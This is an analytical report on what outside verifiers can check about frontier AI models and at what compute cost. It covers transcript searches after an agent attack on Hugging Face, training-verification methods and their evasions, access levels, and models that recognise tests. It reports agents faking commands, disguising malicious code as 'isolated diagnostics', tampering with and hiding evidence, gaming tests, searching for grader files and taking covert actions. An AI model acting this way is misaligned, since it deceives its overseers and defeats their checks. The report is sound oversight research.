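If a search of n transcripts finds nothing and would have caught a fraction s of any cases present, the upper limit from the rule of three becomes p ≈ 3/(sn). A reader that catches half the cases doubles the limit. With a very large n, the limit stays low even if s is 10%. But s is usually unknown, and it may be close to zero for behaviour that nobody thought to describe. The investigators' first search for deception missed the faked commands entirely. They found them during follow-up work and then wrote a search specifically for tampering, which still missed some cases.

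Researchers can estimate s by planting cases and counting how many the reader catches. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents pursued a side task along with their assigned one, and another model had to spot the side task. That model's accuracy depended on how strong it was relative to the agent. A verifier may therefore have to pay for a strong model to read a strong agent's transcripts, which limits the savings from using a cheap reader.

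Even a strong model was unreliable at this work. One analysis agent missed a large part of the data behind an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Sol also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. For example, one agent submitted malicious code to a private Hugging Face repository under the label "isolated diagnostics", and Sol's write-up did not make clear that this was deceptive. Wijk and colleagues think a human with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of these errors.

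Sol was also one of the models under investigation, since about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on it. The investigators saw no sign that it had lied to protect other agents, but they were not confident that they would have noticed. A model from another company would reduce this risk, but OpenAI would probably have to send confidential transcripts to a competitor. An open-weight model running on OpenAI's machines would also avoid sending the transcripts to a competitor, though it might be worse at reading them.

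The investigators' time was also a limit, so more credits would only have produced more unread analysis. The analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages, and for some searches, including one on how the attacking agents organised themselves into teams, the investigators didn't have time to read and use much of what they wrote.

A search across a developer's whole business has to be much shallower. When Anthropic reviewed its own models' activity, it passed 9.2 million flagged transcripts to Claude for closer reading. At $300 each, reading them would have cost about $2.8 billion. Ordinary transcripts are much shorter than the ones in this incident, so each surely cost far less to read, but no developer could give every flagged transcript the attention these 1,300 received.

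All of this depends on the transcripts being accurate. METR has since argued that developers should treat the tools that record agents' actions as critical to security, because AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour.

### Running the agents again

Transcripts show what agents did and how they reasoned, but they are weaker evidence of what caused the behaviour. Investigators can test a possible cause by changing the conditions and running the agents again. The Decoder reports that METR wants outside investigators to be able to run every model involved in a serious incident and reproduce the behaviour in similar situations. METR also wants them to use models to search the training data for earlier examples, and says it would help to repeat training with parts of the data removed. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

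At OpenAI, the investigators could not run the model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack. Extra credits would not have helped, because the company had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either.

For an investigator with access, the cost would depend heavily on whether the behaviour involved one agent or many. Suppose the investigator thinks that impossible tasks raise the share of agents that cheat from 10% to 20%. The earlier formula for comparing two rates gives about 200 runs with possible tasks and 200 with impossible ones. At $400 a run, the experiment costs $160,000.

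To learn what makes a group of agents launch an attack, the investigator has to run the whole group again. At the same price, running 1,200 agents costs $480,000 and yields only one observation of group behavior. Ten repeats under each of two conditions would cost $9.6 million and would reliably detect only a large difference between the conditions. A smaller group would be cheaper, but it might never set up a message board.

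In *A proposal for better informing the public about loss-of-control risks*, published on October 14, 2026, METR estimates that a rigorous two-month inquiry would cost more than $10 million. If the investigators had kept using credits at the same rate for two months, they would have spent about $4 million. The estimate must therefore include heavier model use, other costs, or both.

Few outside groups could pay $10 million for an investigation. METR raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates* page, and one investigation would take about a seventh of that. METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May, documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Investigating all of them at that price would cost $440 million, but METR proposes deep investigations only for the most serious.

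Outsiders can also review a safety claim with almost no compute. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on the company's own report. Reviewers working this way can find gaps in a developer's argument, but they are unlikely to discover an incident the developer missed or left out.

### Checks on a model's internals

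Tests and transcripts are evidence about a model's behaviour. Interpretability researchers study activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it runs, which might reveal something the model conceals in its output. An API normally returns only the output, so a verifier needs either a copy of the model or a developer willing to run the analysis.

In one method, researchers train an "oracle", a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers questions about them. MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026) describes an experiment by Fornasiere and colleagues on 20 versions of Gemma-2-9B-IT, an open-weight model with 9 billion parameters. Earlier researchers had trained each version to hint at a secret word without saying it. Fornasiere and colleagues trained a separate oracle for each version.

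Each oracle was an adapter, a small set of extra parameters added to a model whose original parameters stay fixed. Training an adapter takes about 4N FLOP per token, compared with 6N for a full model, because the computer does not calculate changes to the fixed parameters. Suppose a verifier trains an adapter on 100 million tokens for the imaginary 100-billion-parameter model whose training cost $20 million. This would take about 1/225,000 of the compute used for the original training and cost roughly $90. At two bytes per parameter, the model fills 200 gigabytes of memory, so the verifier also needs at least three chips with 80 gigabytes each.

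Other interpretability methods can need far more storage. A model with 100 layers and a width of 12,000 produces 1.2 million activations per token, which take up 2.4 megabytes. Saving them all for a billion tokens takes 2.4 petabytes. Saving one layer takes only 24 terabytes, but a researcher may choose the wrong layer.

For oracles, getting the right models may be harder than paying for the compute. In another of Fornasiere and colleagues' experiments, oracles were given differences between activations from a model with a hidden trait related to submarines. Oracles built on two other models scored about 0.7, while one built on the submarine model itself scored about 0.03. Using raw activations lowered every score, but the oracle built on the submarine model still did worst. The same pattern held across seven ways of training the models. One possible explanation is that an oracle inherits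 its base model's tendency to conceal the trait. If this also happens in frontier models, a verifier would need a second, related model without the suspected trait, and often only the developer would have one.

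## Checking claims about how a model was trained

Tests of a finished model, including tests of its internals, reveal little about how the developer made it. Two developers could use different data, or very different amounts of compute, and end up with models that behave similarly.

A verifier can check a claim about training by repeating the run, but this could take as much compute as the developer used. Arithmetic on the developer's published figures takes almost no compute but proves much less. Researchers have therefore looked for methods that give better evidence than arithmetic without requiring a second training run.

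### Arithmetic on published figures

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, an open-weight model, and reported that training it had taken 2,788,000 hours on Nvidia H800 chips, or $5,576,000 at $2 an hour. Epoch AI noted a surprising amount of scepticism about figures this low.

The 6ND formula gives a quick check. V3 has 37 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the main stage of training took about

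6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

DeepSeek reported 180,000 chip-hours per trillion tokens, or 2.66 million chip-hours for this stage. Each chip must therefore have performed about 3.4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. Epoch AI puts the chip's top speed at 1.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second in the 8-bit number format that DeepSeek used, so the chips ran at about 23% of their top speed, well within the 15% to 35% that Epoch AI assumes for training.

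A comparison with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B also supports the figure. Willison pointed out that Meta used 30.84 million GPU-hours, 11 times as many as DeepSeek, to train on about the same amount of text. Llama uses all 405 billion of its parameters for every token, so the formula gives 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is also 11 times the total for V3. The two companies' chips therefore worked at nearly the same speed, and V3 took fewer hours because it has fewer active parameters.

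This check is loose. The main stage could have taken 4.1 million hours with the chips at 15% of their top speed, or 1.7 million at 35%, so DeepSeek could have left out a third of the true hours without the result looking odd. Only a gross understatement would have been obvious from the arithmetic. A total below about 600,000 hours would have required the chips to run faster than their top speed.

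The check also relies on DeepSeek's own numbers. Outsiders can count the parameters of an open-weight model, but not the tokens it was trained on. If DeepSeek had trained on twice as much text for twice as long and reported half of each figure, the implied speed would have been the same.

Even if every number is right, the $5.6 million covers only part of what V3 cost to develop. heise online's *DeepSeek* quotes the company's own caveat that the figure includes only the official training run and excludes earlier research and experiments. If that run's share of research compute was similar to the shares Denain and Wu estimated for three other developers (9.6% to 22.6%), the total would be $25 million to $58 million. The formula cannot be used to check such a total, because the failed experiments are not part of the finished model.

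### Repeating the whole run

A verifier with $5.6 million and DeepSeek's data and code could train V3 again. No outside group appears to have published an exact repeat of a frontier model's training. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) points out that a government that repeated every run would have to spend as much on compute as all AI developers combined.

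In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) repeated the training of some small image classifiers. They trained one, ResNet-20, on 50,000 small pictures for 78,000 steps, then trained it again from the same starting parameters, on the same pictures in the same order. The distance between the two sets of final parameters was 0.955, on a scale where 1 is the distance between two models trained independently. The repeat was therefore hardly closer to the original than an unrelated model would have been.

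The cause is rounding. Chips store numbers with limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in a 16-bit format. If a chip adds 65,504 and −65,504 and then adds 1, it gets 1. If it first adds −65,504 and 1, it should get −65,503, but the format can't represent that number, so the chip rounds it to −65,504. Adding 65,504 then gives 0. Different chips add in different orders. On one short calculation whose true answer is 0.002, an Nvidia A100 gave 0.0020 and an Nvidia L40S gave 0.

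Each training step starts from the result of the previous one, so these small differences grow. Jia and colleagues tried software settings that remove some of the randomness. This reduced the distance to 0.569 for ResNet-20 but did not help with a larger network. The settings also made training require much more computation and lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point.

A verifier cannot refute a claim about training by repeating the run and getting different parameters, because repeating an honest developer's run would also give different parameters. A repeat can show that the stated procedure produces a model of similar ability with about the stated compute. That would be useful against an exaggerated claim, but, like a repeat of OpenAI's 88-hour proof search, it would show only that the run could have happened as described.

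The verifier could instead compare how the two runs progressed. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) had a verifier train a reference model and compare statistics about each training step, such as the size and consistency of the changes to the parameters. Verification took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much compute as one training run, on networks with at most 500,000 parameters.

The statistical tests detected runs in which a cheater had reversed enough of the changes, but none could distinguish honest records from fabricated ones that reused genuine statistics. Most of the system's accuracy against the attacks tested came from repeating a few short stretches of the training, which required much less computation and took less than 1.5 seconds per submission.

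### Recomputing samples

Short stretches of training are reproducible even when whole runs are not. When Jia and colleagues repeated single steps, the distance was about 0.001 on the same scale. Their method, proof-of-learning, uses this fact:

1. During training, the developer regularly saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the model's parameters at that moment. It also records the settings and which data it used between each checkpoint and the next.
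2. The developer signs and timestamps these records, or publishes a hash of them. A hash is a short digital fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the records.
3. The verifier chooses some stretches, loads the checkpoint at the start of each, and trains to the next checkpoint with the same data and settings.
4. The verifier measures the distance between the result and the developer's next checkpoint. Rounding explains a small distance, while a large one suggests that the record is false.

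Suppose a fraction s of the stretches are false and the verifier picks k stretches at random. Nguyen and colleagues show that the chance of picking at least one false stretch is at least 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ.

| Share of stretches that are false | 10 checked | 30 checked | 100 checked | 300 checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | 96% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 10% | 26% | 63% | 95% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 3% | 10% | 26% |

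If a fraction s of the stretches between saved checkpoints were misreported, then by the rule of three, repeating about 3/s randomly chosen stretches would give a 95% chance of catching at least one, however long the training run was. The cost depends on the length of each stretch. If DeepSeek had saved 10,000 checkpoints of V3, repeating one stretch would take about 270 chip-hours and cost $530. Repeating 30 would cost $16,000, or 0.3% of the training cost. The checkpoints would take up about 14 petabytes, though, because V3 has 685 billion parameters in total, at two bytes each. With only 100 checkpoints, storage would fall to 140 terabytes, but checking 30 stretches would mean repeating 30% of the training.

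Jia and colleagues save compute by checking the stretches of training in which the parameters changed most, since invented checkpoints tend to leave unusually large jumps. Choi and colleagues added tests that need little enough compute to run on every stretch. They found that a language model predicts text it has just trained on slightly better than comparable text it has not seen, and that the difference is greatest at the next checkpoint. A verifier can look for this effect without training anything.

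Their method tests 1% of the data. For each item in that sample, the verifier makes four measurements, two on the item itself at neighbouring checkpoints and two on comparison data. Each measurement costs about a third as much as training on the item. The verifier's total cost, as a share of the training cost, is therefore

4 × 0.01 × ⅓ + q ≈ 1.3% + q

where q is the share of stretches that the verifier also repeats. For V3, the 1.3% would be about $74,000.

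In experiments on a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, these tests exposed invented checkpoints and records that joined parts of two different runs. They could not expose extra training data the developer had hidden, because a verifier cannot test a model's memory of text that the verifier does not know about. Repeating the affected stretch of training exposed the extra data, even when it was only 5% of the total. But the verifier has to choose that stretch, and Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a modest amount of extra data in a few stretches would escape detection.

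The method therefore suits claims about roughly how much data a developer used and what kind. It would not help much to show that a model never trained on one mathematician's unpublished draft.

### Weaknesses of recomputation

Repeating a stretch of training shows that the stated data and settings lead from one checkpoint to the next, but it does not rule out other accounts that also fit. According to Nguyen and colleagues, researchers later found ways to fabricate records that pass the original proof-of-learning check with less computation than honest training requires. Some of these attacks use carefully chosen starting parameters or artificial data.

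Choi and colleagues calculate both the starting parameters and the order of the data from a hash of the dataset. Changing a single item scrambles both, which makes it very hard to design a false training history that ends at a chosen model. But the developer must have the whole dataset before training starts, so the method can't be used for reinforcement learning, where the model generates data during training. If a developer spends as much compute on reinforcement learning as on earlier training, as xAI's chart suggested for Grok 4, the method covers only half the computation.

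The training code could also be deceptive. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) gives the example of code that inserts results prepared in advance instead of calculating them. It lists many possible safeguards, such as inspecting the code and checking that the model's performance improves at a normal rate, but concludes it is unclear which would be enough.

A cheat can also try to hide changes inside the allowance for rounding. In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured how much honest results differ across ten GPUs and based their limits on those differences. They compare the changes that training makes at many points in the distribution, since a single overall distance can hide a large change to a few parameters. With fixed settings, the system wrongly rejected fewer than 0.5% of honest results. None of the attacks they tried succeeded, while each of three earlier methods,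 including proof-of-learning, failed in at least one setting.

OVIG's checks added 14.3% to the computation, not counting the one-off work of setting the limits. Su and colleagues designed OVIG for companies that pay a contractor to adapt an existing open model. It has not been shown to work for training a frontier model from scratch.

Badash and colleagues want to remove the need for an allowance for numerical differences. They worked out how three generations of Nvidia chips round and add numbers, then wrote software that runs on an ordinary processor and, in their tests, reproduced every result of the chips' matrix multiplications exactly. Matrix multiplication is the main operation in training, but the verifier must also reproduce the others. Ordinary processors are also much slower than GPUs, so the approach is better suited to small samples.

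Inference is easier to repeat exactly than training. *EigenAI* (2026) reports that its system made GPU inference repeatable to the last bit with negligible loss of speed. Repeatable inference helps customers check which model a company is running for them, but not how the company trained it.

### Accounting for all the chips

Recomputation can support a claim that a declared run took place, but it does not rule out undeclared runs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes compute accounting, in which the operator of a data centre declares everything its chips did and the verifier repeats a sample of that work to confirm it. If the declared work uses nearly all of the available compute, too little was left for a large secret run.

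DeepSeek's calculation for V3 assumed a cluster of 2,048 chips, which supplies 17.9 million chip-hours a year. V3 used 2.8 million of them. To rule out a secret run, the company would have to account for the other 15.1 million, enough for five more models like V3. It would also have to show that it had no other chips. heise online reports claims that DeepSeek had access to tens of thousands.

An honest developer's stated figure may not match the computation its chips performed. Chips often repeat operations during training to save memory, so a run described as 10²⁵ FLOP may have taken 1.5 × 10²⁵. A verifier who relied on the stated figure would find a third of the computation unexplained. A dishonest operator could also declare work that the chips never did, to hide a secret run.

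Verifiers could guard against false declarations by recording the data that moves between servers. A connection carrying 100 gigabytes per second would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so verifiers would have to keep only samples or hashes. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) outlines a possible method in which the verifier picks a recorded hash and the developer repeats the corresponding work in a separate cluster. If the repeat produces the same hash, the main cluster must have done that work.

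Engineers are only beginning to build such systems. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes a pilot the company is building on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. It also describes a test site run by the startup Lucid Computing, where a government-funded team attacks verification methods and publishes the results, including the failures.

### Cryptographic proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer show that it carried out a computation correctly without revealing its model or data. The developer first publishes a commitment to the parameters, which, like a hash, prevents it from substituting a different model later. It then expresses the computation as a huge set of equations and encodes the numbers in them as polynomials.

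The polynomials that encode the computation are equal everywhere if every step is correct, but differ at almost every point if even one step is wrong. The verifier therefore only has to compare them at a few random points, and the chance of accepting a false result is negligible. This is a much stronger check than recomputing samples, because a verifier who repeats 30 of 1,000 stretches of the computation will usually miss a single false one.

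Proving cryptographically that a model was trained as claimed takes the developer a lot of computation. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) reports that an early system, VeriML, took 16.7 seconds to prove 1.5 seconds of training on a small image network. Checking the proof took 1.2 seconds, so the verifier could have repeated the training in about the same time. Later systems made checking much faster, but producing the proof still took a lot of computation.

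Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) compare several of these systems with their own in *zkLLMPoT*. The table also includes a measurement from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) of zkLLM, a system that proves inference.

| System | What it proves | Parameters | Time to prove | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZKAudit | One training step | 3.5 million | 328 seconds | 0.006 seconds |
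| Kaizen | One training step | 10.1 million | 882 seconds | 0.13 seconds |
| zkLLM | One use of a finished model | 7 billion | 388 seconds | 2.4 seconds |
| zkLLMPoT | A finished model's score on 512 tokens | 1.1–1.5 billion | 41–59 seconds | Under 0.5 seconds |
| zkLLMPoT | The same | 13 billion | 131 seconds | Under 0.5 seconds |

Choi and colleagues' GPT-2 run had 18,000 steps. At Kaizen's speed, proving a run of that length would take 184 days, even for a network a twelfth of the size. Some systems are much faster, such as zkDL, which can prove a step in under a second on a different network of about 10 million parameters. But Liang and colleagues consider it prohibitively expensive to prove the full training of a large language model.

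Developers can reduce the computation needed by proving less. *VeriLoRA* (2025) covers only the training of an adapter. zkLLMPoT does not cover training. The developer commits to a finished model before an auditor chooses some text, so the developer cannot train on that text beforehand. The developer then proves how well the model predicts the text.

zkLLMPoT can therefore handle much larger models, and its cost does not depend on how long the training took. But it cannot verify how much compute or data the developer used, or what procedure it followed. The times in the table are also totals for the main operations, which Liang and colleagues measured separately on artificial numbers. They are not measurements of a complete proof.

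The overhead of a proof is large even when it covers only running a model, not training it. An A100 chip working at 10% of its top speed would process 512 tokens with a 1.3-billion-parameter model in about 0.04 seconds. The proof for a model of that size takes 59 seconds on the same kind of chip, more than 1,000 times as long. If a proof of V3's training had the same overhead, it would cost more than $5.6 billion.

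### Chips that record their own work

Hardware attestation is meant to provide similar evidence with much less computation. The chip maker builds a secret key into each chip, and the chip uses it to sign a record of its work. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature almost instantly.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes adding a processor to each AI chip to count the chip's operations. Every intermediate result would carry a receipt showing how many operations had gone into it. A verifier could follow the receipts back to the random starting parameters and add up the total. If DeepSeek had used such chips, it could not have reported half the actual tokens and hours without contradicting the receipts.

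This evidence is reliable only if the chips are secure. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) notes that someone with unlimited physical access to a chip can defeat its protections, and a developer that owns its chips has that access. The chip's maker could also help a developer by building in a secret way to switch off the records. Google designs many of the chips it uses to train its models. For those chips, the maker and the developer are the same company, so an attestation is little more reliable than the company's own statement.

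Shavit's solution is for each chip to save a hash of the parameters in its memory at random moments. Inspectors would later check a random sample of chips for tampering and collect their hashes, and the developer would have to produce training records that account for the hashes.

Shavit calculates how many chips inspectors would need to examine each year for a 90% chance of catching a forbidden run within 30 days of its end:

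| Size of the run (FLOP) | Owner has 1,000 chips | Owner has 100,000 chips | Owner has 10 million chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6 × 10²⁴ (slightly smaller than V3) | 29 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| 1.3 × 10²⁶ | Too few chips for the run | 60 | 6,020 |
| 1.3 × 10²⁸ | Too few chips for the run | Too few chips for the run | 58 |

Larger training runs are easier to catch because they use more of the owner's chips. But inspectors must know about all the chips, and older chips may lack the necessary security features.

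### Who does the work

The methods divide the work differently between the verifier and the developer, and all of them need some cooperation from the developer.

| Method | Verifier's work | Developer's extra work | Cooperation needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | A few minutes | None | Published figures for parameters, tokens and chip-hours |
| Full repeat | At least as much compute as the original run | Almost none | Data, code and settings |
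| Recomputing samples | About 1.3% of the training compute, plus any stretches repeated | Storing checkpoints | Checkpoints, data and code |
| Compute accounting | Repeating samples of all the work done | Recording all the work done | A full list of chips and what they did |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Seconds or less per proof | Possibly over 1,000 times the original computation | Commitments and proofs, but no secrets |
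| Hardware attestation | Checking signatures and inspecting some chips | Small, once it has suitable chips | Approved chips, and access for inspectors |

Zero-knowledge proofs move nearly all of the computation to the developer and protect its secrets best, but they require far too much computation to be used for training a frontier model. Hardware attestation also leaves the verifier with little computation, and it shifts much of the burden to the chip maker, whom both the developer and the verifier must trust.

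A verifier can also shift some of the cost of recomputation to the developer. Choi and colleagues suggest asking the developer to repeat a chosen stretch of training on its own machines, saving checkpoints more often, so that the verifier can check a smaller piece. With 100 extra checkpoints, a $530 stretch of V3's training would become 100 pieces costing about $5 each. But a dishonest developer could confine the false part to one piece, so the verifier would still have to run the cheaper tests on all of them.

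Recomputation also requires the developer to hand over its most valuable secrets, the training data and model parameters. Choi and colleagues suggest running the checks on an isolated cluster that both sides trust, so that the secrets never leave it. Checking a claim by arithmetic doesn't require such a cluster, but a developer can prevent it by not publishing the model's size or how much text it was trained on.

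## Limits on outside checking that more computing power would not remove

A verifier needs the developer's data, code and checkpoints to repeat part of a training run. Testing a finished model requires less cooperation, but still some. If the developer has not released the model's parameters, the model runs only on machines that the developer controls or authorises, however many chips an outsider owns.

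Outside scrutiny may be weak mainly because outsiders lack access, in which case more compute would change little. *Evaluation Awareness*, by the policy think tank IAPS, lists the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation among the testers that lack the time and model access for rigorous work. The government could buy its testers more chips, but that would not give them more time or model access.

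### Permission, rate limits and deadlines

In July 2026, soon after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some testers said they now got only days, rather than weeks, to study a model before its release. Researchers often shared one API connection with other testers, and its rate limit kept them from running large tests in the time they had. The tests were also becoming too expensive.

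Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that all of these problems feel "downstream" of companies giving access voluntarily. Testers need a company to keep granting access, so they are presumably reluctant to insist on two more weeks of testing. Voluntary access can still be generous. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all let METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning, though they could have declined.

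Chan's explanation fits deadlines and rate limits, which a developer can choose to relax, better than it fits the cost of benchmarks. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder version of a popular cybersecurity benchmark, in which models must find and exploit serious unpublished vulnerabilities. To build it responsibly, EquiStamp would have to buy information about each vulnerability for $50,000 to $100,000, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments. Information about twenty vulnerabilities would cost $1 million to $2 million before any model attempted the test, and neither permission nor more compute would lower that price.

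Rate limits and deadlines set a ceiling that a tester's money cannot raise. If a tester has B dollars, a token costs p dollars, and the developer allows r tokens a minute for t minutes, then

tokens available = the smaller of B/p and r × t

If four testers equally share a limit of 2 million tokens a minute, each can use 3.6 billion tokens in five days. The search for a 1-in-10,000 failure described earlier needs 30,000 rollouts of a million tokens each, or 30 billion tokens, which would take one tester 42 days. Even with $1.5 million to spend, a tester could finish only 3,600 rollouts in five days, or 12% of the search. If none of them showed the failure, the tester could rule out failure rates above about 1 in 1,200.

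A short deadline also limits what kind of test is possible. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) states that evaluators with three weeks or less usually cannot design new tests, build suitable scaffolds or rerun tests that failed. More chips can speed up running a test but not writing one. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025.

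Even a long testing period may come too late if it starts only when the model is finished. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the final version could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model could do harm inside the company months before its release. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every internal use of the model, and outside testers cannot check those procedures by testing the model alone.

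Outside checkers who wait for the release don't need special permission, since anyone can then buy access. But the public version has safeguards that can hide what the model can do, and it has its own rate limits. Any findings also come too late to affect the decision to release.

### What each level of access can establish

Charnock and colleagues distinguish between access to a model, information about it, and the time allowed. They divide access into black-box, grey-box and white-box, following a 2024 paper by Casper and colleagues. Apollo Research's *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), a summary by one of the groups behind that paper, argues that looking inside a model gives greater confidence in claims about its safety because it can show why the model behaves as it does.

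| Access | What the verifier can do | What this can establish | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send requests and read the output, sometimes including the model's reasoning and with safeguards off | That the model has an ability or fault that appears in testing | Backdoors, and abilities that the tester's prompts do not bring out |
| Grey-box | Also see token probabilities, change how the model picks tokens, and fine-tune it | More precise estimates from fewer runs, and abilities that safety training had suppressed | Faults that leave little trace in the output |
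| White-box | Also read and change the model's activations, and use gradients | Whether the model represents something internally that it does not state | How the fault arose, unless the developer also shares training records |

A backdoor is a trigger that somebody has trained into a model to switch on hidden behaviour. If the trigger is a sequence of five tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 3 × 10²³ possible sequences, far more than any tester could try. Gradients show how a small change to the input would affect the output, so a tester with white-box access can search in promising directions. That search is feasible, though it may also fail.

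Testers can fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own data, to help check a claim that it lacks a dangerous ability. If a small amount of training brings the ability out, the model probably already had it and its refusals hid it. Testers have to keep the training small, because too much could teach the model an ability it lacked.

Access to token probabilities can reduce the compute a test needs. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, then picks one at random according to those probabilities. On a test with one-word answers, a tester with black-box access sees only the word the model picked, while a tester with grey-box access can also see that the correct word had, for example, a 70% chance.

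If the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 100% across the questions, the variance of a single result is 1/4. Of this, 1/6 comes from the model picking its answer at random and 1/12 from differences between questions. A tester who can see the probabilities can remove the 1/6, and so needs only a third as many questions for the same precision. This reduction is harder to get with a reasoning model, because its answer depends on a long chain of thought that also varies from run to run.

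Evaluators may also receive little information about the model. OpenAI once attested to METR that METR's findings did not contradict the company's own results. This was better than no information, but METR had to trust OpenAI's comparison. With the full internal reports and transcripts, an evaluator could judge whether a low score reflected a weak model or a weak test.

Developers have reasons to refuse deeper access. Enough token probabilities can reveal a model's internal dimensions, and a record of successful attacks on a safeguard would help criminals. Charnock and colleagues think developers can mostly control these risks by keeping the parameters on their own servers or having evaluators work on site. Anthropic and OpenAI have already given British and American government testers several versions of their safety filters, along with details of known weaknesses.

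Charnock and colleagues conclude that grey-box access is "clearly within reach" for developers. As of January 2026, they had found no case of outside evaluators using white-box access on a closed model, but they relied on public information, and some arrangements may be secret.

### Open-weight models

Anyone can read an open-weight model's activations, fine-tune it and keep testing the same version for years without permission. The developer cannot set a rate limit or deadline, or withdraw the model as OpenAI withdrew the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack. This is why much of the evidence that white-box methods find hidden faults comes from open models.

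The tester still has to pay for the machines. A model with a trillion parameters, somewhat larger than DeepSeek-V3, fills 1,000 gigabytes of memory at one byte per parameter, which takes at least 13 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Processing text also takes memory, so in practice the tester would rent two servers with eight chips each. At $2.50 per chip-hour, the 16 chips cost $40 an hour, or about $29,000 for a month of continuous use.

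If the model uses 40 billion of its parameters for each token, and the chips run at 10% of their top speed, they process about 20,000 tokens a second. The 2.5-billion-token test in the earlier example would take 35 hours and cost about $1,400. Storing each parameter in half a byte would fit the model onto one server, but such coarse rounding can change the model's behaviour, and the tester would be checking a slightly different model.

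Fine-tuning every parameter takes far more memory than training only an adapter. A common method needs about 16 bytes per parameter, because the computer must store gradients and running averages of earlier changes as well as the parameters themselves. A model with a trillion parameters would need about 16 terabytes, which takes 200 chips to hold.

The typical academic with four GPUs could not load this model, so the 2020 argument about compute applies almost unchanged to open-weight models. A grant for chips would let such a researcher check more claims about them. But the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by some months, and the most important claims are often about the newest closed models. More chips would not give researchers access to those models' weights.

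### Models that recognise tests

More runs give a more precise answer only if the model behaves in tests as it does in ordinary use. Suppose a model recognises a share w of its tests and behaves perfectly in those, while in the rest it fails at its real rate, p. The tester measures a failure rate of (1 − w)p. After n clean runs, the rule of three becomes

p ≈ 3/((1 − w)n)

If the model recognises 90% of its tests, the tester needs ten times as many runs to support the same claim. If it recognises all of them, no number of clean runs provides evidence about its ordinary behaviour. The tester also has to estimate how often the model recognises tests, which is hard to do from its answers alone.

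*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) gives figures of 1–2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for some experimental models trained with reinforcement learning. These are different models, so the figures do not show a steady trend. Some models also searched for the files that would grade them.

Whether a model recognises a test matters less if recognition doesn't change what it does. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with Brundage's organisation AVERI, describes an experiment on OpenAI's o3. When researchers removed the model's reasoning about being tested, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such reasoning, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. The experiment required editing the model's reasoning, which an ordinary API does not allow.

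Reading a model's reasoning isn't enough either, because the model may recognise a test without writing that down. Anthropic found signs of test recognition in Claude Mythos Preview's activations in 6.5% of cases, compared with 0.8% in its written reasoning. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signals linked to test recognition in two of its models, some kinds of misbehaviour increased. Changing activations can have side effects, so the increase may not be entirely due to the models believing the situation was real.

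Apollo Research concludes that evaluators should assume a model's awareness of being tested always affects black-box results. That goes further than the evidence, which covers only a few models and kinds of behaviour, and Apollo would also benefit from deeper access to models. It is easier to defend Apollo's narrower proposal that outside evaluators should be able to suppress a model's recognition of tests if the developer's own staff do so when they assess it.

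Chen, Ghersengorin and Conitzer (2025) suggest using game theory to examine what a test can show about a model that reasons strategically. In a simple version, the model thinks there is a probability q that it is being tested. It gains g by misbehaving in real use and loses L if it is caught in a test, so it misbehaves only if

(1 − q)g > qL

If a model can tell tests from real use, it may behave well only in the tests. If it can't, its conduct in a test is a fair sample of its conduct in real use. Money is therefore better spent on making tests realistic than on repeating unrealistic ones. Making them realistic often depends on access to the developer's records of how people use the model.

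### Evaluators inside the companies

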